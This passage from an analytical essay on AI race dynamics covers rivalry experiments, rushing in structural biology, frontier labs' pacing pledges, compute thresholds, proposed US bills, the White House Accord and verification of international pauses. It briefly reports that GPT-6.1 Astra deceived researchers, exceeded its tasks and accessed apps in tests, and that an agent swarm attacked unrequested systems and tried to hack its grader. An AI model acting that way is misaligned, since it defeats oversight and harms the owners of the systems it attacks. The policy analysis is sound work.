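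The paper's main findings come from exploratory analyses that the researchers ran after their predictions failed. The clearest is that people tended to follow their opponents. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model. The researchers had originally planned to use a type of model that allows for some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout. In that type of model, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

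The evidence about falling behind is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step they were behind. That result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the researchers excluded first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that those who were ahead were more likely to choose it again. In a simpler model that assumed position had the same effect on everyone, players who were ahead also chose Unsafe slightly more often.

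I therefore take the experiment as moderate evidence that recklessness spreads between rivals, but as very little evidence that followers are more reckless than leaders. Unsafe players could ruin only themselves, so the experiment leaves out the main danger in most AI race models, which is harm to others. Every race also had two players, so the experiment cannot show whether fewer competitors would be safer.

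### Rushing in structural biology

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studied a real race among structural biologists, whose careers were at stake. They work out the shapes of proteins, and whoever publishes a shape first gets more of the credit. They usually can't see how far their rivals have got, which makes the field a useful comparison for AI laboratories working on secret methods.

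Biologists deposit their results in a public database, the Protein Data Bank, which scores how precisely each result fits the experimental data. These scores measure the quality of the work separately from the importance of the protein. The database also shows when two teams worked on the same protein at the same time.

Hill and Stein estimated how promising each protein had looked beforehand. They used facts scientists would have known at the start, such as the protein's type, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how often other scientists would cite the result. Then they compared proteins at the 90th percentile of promise with those at the 10th.

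| Outcome | More promising proteins, compared with less promising ones |
|---|---|
| Chance that two teams raced for the same protein | 3.8 percentage points higher, from a base of about 6 percent |
| Time from collecting the data to depositing the result | About two and a half months shorter, from a base of 1.8 years |
| Quality score | 0.7 standard deviations lower |

So scientists did their least careful work on the problems they considered most important. Allowing for the proteins' size and complexity, since important ones could be harder to solve, reduced the quality gap by only about 10 percent. Hill and Stein also compared projects led by the same scientist, to check whether careless scientists were choosing the most promising projects. The quality gap shrank to about half a standard deviation, and the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.

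The paper's best test uses publicly funded "structural genomics" groups, whose job was to map as many kinds of protein as possible. Only 19 percent of these groups' results led to a publication, compared with 83 percent for other scientists, so they had much less reason to worry about coming second. They spent slightly longer on more promising proteins, and the quality of their work fell less as promise rose than other scientists' did. If the complexity of promising proteins fully explained the drop in quality, it should have been about as large in both groups. The comparison is imperfect because the structural genomics groups mostly worked on simpler, less studied proteins.

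Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with researchers from several fields, randomly varying how much competition each expected. Those who expected more competition worked faster and did fewer quality checks.

In Hill and Stein's model, scientists rush more when a rival is more likely to enter, when rivals start close together, and when the first to finish gets a much larger share of the credit. A shift to algorithms could create all of these conditions in AI if a very valuable method were cheap to look for. Repeating an experiment could not repair a catastrophic AI failure, whereas in structural biology later experiments recovered most of the quality lost to rushing, at an estimated cost of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971.

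### What AI companies say about slowing down

Many people at the leading laboratories believe they are in this kind of race. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, says that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow AI development across the whole frontier.

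In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI progress should slow down. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei thought a more capable swarm with similar faults might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

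He argued that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk if companies used them for alignment research. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits with their governments' help, and that those governments then seek a wider agreement. Anthropic committed only to the first proposal.

*'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him within a day. One would expect this from firms that prefer pacing to racing but won't do it alone, as in the middle range of danger in Fudenberg and Koh's model. One would also expect it from firms that want to look responsible and doubt that anyone will hold them to it. How firms act when their rivals have promised nothing is better evidence.

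### What they have given up

OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had reportedly planned to launch it in October. In internal tests, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar (2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

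This counts against the simplest version of the race argument, in which a firm with close rivals releases whatever it has. But OpenAI probably gave up less than it might seem by holding the model back, because it had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and still had a new flagship to sell. It also had a commercial reason for the decision, since customers would have disliked an assistant that deceived them and exceeded its instructions. A model that pleased its users but put everyone else at risk would be a harder test of a firm's restraint.

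Anthropic's delay came earlier in a model's development. On November 30, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

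Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters who modelled the delay disagree. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gives estimates for both measures in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) gives another for the 14-day wait.

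| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pre-training (Lifland) | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model (Lifland) | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model (Lifland) | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model (Gould and Bostock) | Superintelligence | 37 days |

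A six-week delay to a run can set Anthropic back by only a few days because its staff and AI models can keep inventing and testing methods in the meantime, then use them in the delayed run. The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it slows the research itself. The slowdown is small, though, since researchers can keep using the previous, slightly worse model.

Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low. All of these figures come from versions of the AI Futures Project's model, so they are not independent evidence. But even if the true figures were several times higher, Anthropic's measures would gain far less time than the one or two years that Amodei said could make a large difference. The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's plans to driving towards the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour. In *Dario Amodei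 quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he changes the 50 to 85.

However, the number of days doesn't fully measure what the delay achieves. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to prevent the theft of its next model, that could matter much more than having the model two days later. Outsiders also can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had just finished one round of pre-training and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway.

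### How much do companies spend on safety?

These decisions are harder to judge because the leading developers publish no comparable figures for the share of their staff, money or compute that normally goes to safety. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and explaining the risks, but he gives no number.

A figure for how much a company spends on safety would not mean much without a shared definition of safety work. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful, so one company could count all of that work as safety and another could count none. Denain and Wu's estimates of OpenAI's research spending separate final training runs from everything else but do not separate out safety. Gan's race model starts from the assumption that laboratories spend 5 percent of their compute on safety, and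 nobody outside the companies can say whether that is close to the real share.

Without such figures, there is no good way to test whether firms cut safety spending when a rival catches up. Such a test would be the most direct check of the race models and would need only a few years of consistent accounts.

### Are leaders more careful than followers?

Both companies that publicly held back in autumn 2026 were at the front of the field. This fits the idea that a lead gives a firm room to be careful, but it is weak evidence. Newspapers report it when a leader shelves a model, while a follower could do the same unnoticed. Anthropic's founders also say they started the company to make AI safer, so it might have held back even without a lead.

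Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggests that the leading American companies can now be more cautious because Chinese companies have begun to fall behind. The timing fits, since the delay came in the same month as the new limits on Chinese companies' access to American chips abroad. But Anthropic still led its American rivals by a few months at most. If the delay had set it back six weeks, it would have lost half of a three-month lead. If the delay set it back only a few days, as Lifland's model implies, the decision does not show that Anthropic would give up much of its lead for safety.

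Structural biology gives better evidence that people take more care when they are less afraid of coming second, but the structural genomics groups were careful because they had a different job, and they had no lead to protect. A leading AI company may still worry a great deal about losing its position. On this evidence, a lead probably makes it easier for a firm to be careful if it already wants to be, but there is little reason to think that a lead makes careless firms take more care.

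A careful leader can also do harm by leading. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field, although he thinks it also helps Anthropic influence other companies. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic leads its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as a race to adopt better safety practices. He thinks this does more harm than good if even the best practices are far from good enough.

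### Recruits, customers and courts

Amodei's "race to the top" depends on rewards for safety that most race models leave out. He says many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few recruits do this, he says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen a similar effect with customers and the press.

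This is plausible because AI laboratories compete hard for researchers. But it is one chief executive's account of his own strategy, and he gives no figures. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may mention safety because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give other companies a false impression of how much safety matters to recruits. The method also works best for practices that recruits can see and compare, and they would struggle to judge how carefully a company tests a secret training method.

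Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement of the delay, according to a Reuters report that Parekh cites, so investors did not obviously punish the company for it. This is very weak evidence, because it covers one morning's trading in a company that had listed less than two weeks before. Investors may also have thought, as Lifland does, that the delay would change little.

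Customers have good reason to care whether an AI model lies to them or leaks their data, but much less reason to pay for protection against harm to strangers, such as a cyberattack that someone else carries out with the same model. Lawsuits could partly fill this gap by making developers pay when their carelessness hurts other people. Amodei wants to keep existing liability law alongside new safety rules, but he and Mowshowitz both think liability alone is not enough. The worst disasters might also leave no working court in which to sue the company.

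## How would oversight work if progress stopped showing up as compute?

Governments that want to regulate the most dangerous AI models have mostly used training compute to identify them. Compute is a rough guide to capability, and a developer can estimate it before training starts by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the planned length of the run. Regulators, by contrast, can't test a model's capabilities until the model exists.

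Large training runs are also expensive and hard to hide. A run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 30,000 H100 chips for nearly four months if they ran at 35 percent of their top speed. It would cost roughly $120 million to $560 million on Denain and Wu's assumptions about rents and efficiency.

### The thresholds and how many models exceed them

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as posing "systemic risk", and its developer must assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold if it judges them equally capable. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A Biden administration export rule, no longer in force, also used the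 10²⁶ threshold.

xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model known to pass 10²⁶ operations. That spring, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) and Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that many more would follow.

| Threshold | Date | Central forecast | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations (Kumar and Manning) | End of 2028 | 165 models | 103 to 306 |
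| 10²⁶ operations (Epoch AI) | Start of 2027 | About 30 | 10 to 80 |
| 10²⁶ operations (Kumar and Manning) | End of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| 10²⁶ operations (Epoch AI) | Start of 2030 | 235 | 61 to 528 |
| A tenth of the largest run so far (Kumar and Manning) | Each year, 2025 to 2028 | 14 to 16 new models | 6 to 35 |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90 percent confidence intervals, while Epoch AI's come from a pessimistic and an optimistic scenario for AI investment. Neither forecast translates directly into a number of regulated models. For example, the EU's rules would not cover a Chinese model that nobody offers in Europe, but they might cover a company that modifies someone else's model.

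Both forecasts assume that developers will keep using much more compute. If they turned to better algorithms instead, fewer models would pass the thresholds, but the number of highly capable models might not fall.

### What a better method does to a threshold

Suppose a model needs 2×10²⁶ training operations before it can help an amateur carry out a serious cyberattack. An oversight threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cover it. If someone then finds a method that needs only a tenth of the compute, a model with the same ability would take 2×10²⁵ operations to train, a fifth of the threshold. The training run would cost perhaps $24 million to $110 million, which many neolabs could afford.

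Ordinary progress has the same effect more slowly. The next table assumes methods improve 2.8-fold a year, and the largest training run starts at 5×10²⁶ operations and grows fivefold a year.

| Years from now | Operations needed for the dangerous ability | Fixed threshold | Threshold at a tenth of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2×10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 5×10²⁵ |
| 1 | 7×10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 2.5×10²⁶ |
| 2 | 2.6×10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 1.3×10²⁷ |

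Within a year, both thresholds miss the model. To keep catching it, a regulator would have to lower the threshold 2.8-fold every year, which would bring in more and more harmless models. The relative threshold keeps the number of models manageable, but after two years it is about 50 times too high to catch this one. It is more useful for dangers nobody has seen yet, because those will probably appear first in the largest models.

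Thresholds work much better if a new method helps only large training runs. Suppose a method does nothing for runs below 10²⁶ operations but makes very large runs ten times as efficient. An ability that would have taken 5×10²⁷ operations, ten times the largest known run, now takes 5×10²⁶. That puts it within reach, but only for developers whose runs are still well above the threshold.

A gain that grows with compute but still helps smaller models is less reassuring. If the gain is tenfold for the 5×10²⁷ model and varies with scale as the transformer's gain over the LSTM did, it is still about fourfold for the cyberattack model. That model would need only about 5×10²⁵ operations, half the threshold. Once a large model exists, another developer may also be able to distil some of its abilities into a much smaller one.

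### What could regulators look at instead?

The alternatives differ in what they would reveal and in how many firms a regulator could cover with them.

| Approach | What it reveals | What it misses | With five firms | With fifty firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Large training runs, before they start | Better methods, distillation, and compute that models use while answering | Easy to check | Many filings if runs are large, none if they are small |
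| Rules for large developers | A big firm's work, including research | A small firm with a breakthrough | Covers nearly everyone | Misses newcomers unless the size limit is low |
| Capability tests | What a model can do, whatever its training | Models that nobody submits and abilities that the tests fail to bring out | One expert team could test every model in depth | Needs cheap screening to choose which models to test in depth |
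| Reports on internal models | Progress before release | Whatever a developer leaves out | Staff can question every report | Depends mostly on trust and spot checks |
| Embedded evaluators | Methods, experiments and unreleased models | Whatever a company withholds | Feasible | Probably too few qualified people |

#### Rules for large developers

The first version of the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed in July 2026, is a developer-based rule. Its requirements for audits, incident reports and risk assessments depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Such a rule can still apply to a laboratory that makes its next model with a tenth of the compute.

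How a law measures size affects which companies it covers. Safe Superintelligence has raised billions of dollars but has no product, so a revenue test like California's would probably miss it. A test based on total spending on research and compute would include it. But no reasonable size threshold would cover a team of ten people who had made an important discovery and had not yet raised any money. That is less worrying if they need a much larger training run to use it, because they will have to raise money first.

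#### Capability tests

Capability tests address algorithmic progress most directly because they measure what models can do. American policy has moved toward such testing. The June 2026 executive order asks developers for a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The Center for American Progress describes these as general-purpose models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones. The administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework for these models in August but did not publish it.

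A definition based on "today's most advanced" models needs constant updating, and oversight that starts a month before release may come too late. By then, the developer may have been using the model for its own research for some time, and somebody could have stolen it.

#### Reports on internal models

Regular reports on internal models could fill part of this gap. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* (2026) that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested using this measure to help pace frontier development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a base model is one that has finished pre-training. A better pre-training method would lower perplexity even if the laboratory used no more compute. But base-model perplexity doesn't capture gains from later reinforcement learning, which has been an important source of recent progress.

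#### Embedded evaluators

Evaluators inside a company can find things none of the other approaches would reveal. For example, a compute threshold would not have revealed the acceleration METR found at Anthropic, because METR did not attribute it to faster growth in training compute. Anthropic kept much of the evidence out of METR's published report, but a government evaluator with legal powers could read such evidence without making it public.

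This approach would be the hardest to extend to a frontier with many firms. If each firm needed ten evaluators, five firms would need 50 and fifty would need 500. Evaluators who can judge a secret training method would have to come mostly from the same small pool of people that firms already compete to hire. AI could do part of the work, but then regulators would have to trust that AI. With fifty firms, regulators would do better to screen them all with cheap tests and spending reports, and send evaluators only to those that stand out.

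### The White House Accord

The United States has so far relied mainly on companies' promises. President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, together with executives from six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

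1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole system.

The Accord creates no new legal duties. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

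The promises have since become a little more concrete. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that in early December the companies and the administration's AI task force set deadlines for four of the Accord's main goals. The companies are to hire outside auditors by December 31. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January.

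None of this depends on compute, so the Accord would not become obsolete if progress came from algorithms. But it covers only the companies that signed, so it would not cover a neolab that reached the frontier with a new method.

The Accord also has no rules on how fast companies develop AI. In Gan's race model, it would not slow them down, because each laboratory would gain as much as before by getting ahead. Writing the four layers into law would not change that. The audits could still make development safer, but laboratories would use some of the extra safety to go faster. If audits made safety research 25 percent more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent at the laboratories' old pace, but only to 66 percent because they would speed up.

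Gan's model probably underestimates the value of audits, because it treats them only as a way to increase or improve safety work. An auditor might also find a fault serious enough to delay an AI model. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests, and an outside auditor might have persuaded a less willing company to do the same. But the Accord has no penalty for a company that ignores its auditor, and it doesn't require anyone to publish the results.

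### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would replace promises with legal powers. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None of the bills had become law by early December.

| Bill | Who evaluates models | Main power |
|---|---|---|
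| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | The government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A developer needs approval before it can release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Models must meet government standards, and the regulator can limit how fast capabilities grow |

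The SAFE AI Act would do the most to address hidden algorithmic progress. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally or released them. The regulator could limit either the growth of a model's capabilities or the inputs to its development, and could require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research.

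A limit on compute would become looser every time somebody found a better method. Regulators could avoid this by limiting capabilities instead, but they would need a measure that developers could not easily game.

Hashim and colleagues think the bill's biggest problem is its delay. The government could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt development, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. According to the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, AI may have replaced the best human AI researchers by then.

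The MONITOR Act would partly formalise what the government already does. In June 2026 the administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models from public use. Under a published licensing law, developers would at least know in advance what they had to prove.

### Can countries check on each other?

A national limit on the speed of AI development may not last if another country doesn't slow down. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind that agree to pause. If the follower cheats, it needs 12 months to catch up, because it learns less from the leader as the gap closes. But both countries' computing capacity keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that started later could catch up faster.

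In Gan's example, a country gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 if both race. Suppose inspectors detect cheating at a rate of m per month, and the other country has w months to respond. The cheater escapes detection in that time with probability e^(−mw), so cheating does not pay if

e^(−mw) × 3.2 + (1 − e^(−mw)) × 1.0 ≤ 2.5

This works out to a 32 percent chance of detection within w months. The table converts that into the average time inspectors could take to find a secret programme and still deter it.

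| Months into the pause | Months a secret programme needs to catch up | Longest average detection time that deters cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 31 months |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 months |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 months |

Faster detection costs more. With Gan's numbers, neither country would pay to bring the average detection time below 18 months, because the monitoring would cost more than the agreement was worth. The agreement therefore stops working after 18.9 months. If both countries also commit to matched safety research that inspectors can verify, it lasts 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months. Doubling that cost rules out an agreement from the start.

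Gan says that some of these payoffs are not based on evidence, so the dates should not be taken as forecasts. The more useful, general result is that a pause that is easy to enforce at first can become unenforceable even if nobody breaks it. That is a serious problem for Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for the United States and China to pause for five years from 2035. Deterrence also does not guarantee that no country will cheat, and a country that did would have a 68 percent chance of success if the chance of detection were 32 percent.

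A shift to algorithms would probably make the agreement harder to keep. Inspectors can count chips and audit data centres, but about half of the innovations behind two leading models took no more compute to develop than GPT-2 took to train. A country could secretly search for such methods during a pause and use them when it broke the agreement, leaving its rival less time to respond. To address this, Plan A proposes making research transparent as well as counting chips, but proving that nobody is working on an idea is much harder than proving that a data centre is idle.

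Restraint in one country can also increase the world's risk of a catastrophe. In some of Gan's simulations, rules that make the leader less likely to cause one have this effect, because the follower catches up late in the process, when the models are most dangerous.

### The conflict with competition policy

Competition authorities and safety regulators could easily work against each other. An authority worried about the power of a few AI companies might want to break them up, while a safety regulator might prefer to license those few and let them slow down together.

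Breaking up a leader could be even more dangerous than letting in a new competitor. Both halves would start with the same models, code and methods, so they would be almost exactly level, and there would be two copies of everything to protect from theft. In Gan's race model, going from two laboratories to three raises the chance of catastrophe from 53 to 75 percent. A break-up would also be hard to undo, because researchers at the second company would keep what they know even if the government withdrew a licence.

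The case against joint pacing is just as serious, because an agreement to slow research could be very profitable for the companies that made it. They could stop spending billions on the next model and keep selling the current one without fear that a rival would overtake it. A licensing system could then keep out the newcomers most likely to disrupt the agreement. Incumbents would probably help write the standards because they know the most about the risks, and outsiders would struggle to tell a necessary precaution from a barrier to entry.

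Even an honest licensing system favours large firms. Suppose compliance costs $50 million a year. That is less than a tenth of a percent of Anthropic's annual revenue, but it could be as much as half of Thinking Machines'.

American antitrust law leaves some room for cooperation on safety. Gan notes that the Justice Department judges qualifying research ventures and standard-setting by a "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. He thinks the law can distinguish agreements on safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, although his model does not show that an exemption would be harmless. The Accord already raises this antitrust question because its signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

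The case against breaking up a frontier developer is now stronger than the case for it. Customers can choose among several good models, so they would gain little from one more, and the leading companies are only a few months apart. That could change if one firm pulled far ahead. In the meantime, authorities could limit the leaders' power in other ways, such as stopping a cloud company from using its contracts to control a developer or blocking the purchase of a promising rival.

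Several choices would make joint pacing less like a cartel. The government could set the limits itself and collect information from each company separately, so rivals never had to share their plans. The limits could apply only to dangerous capabilities and expire unless the government renewed them. Companies would still compete on price and service. Licences could apply to models instead of companies, and the government could pay for small developers' tests. A start-up would then face few costs until it had a model close to the frontier.

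The form of the limit would also affect competition. If a regulator let every company's capabilities grow by the same amount each year, the leader would stay ahead for as long as the rule lasted. A common ceiling would let followers catch up while the frontier moved slowly. That would be better for competition, but several companies might reach the ceiling together, and they would be in a very close race if the government lifted it.
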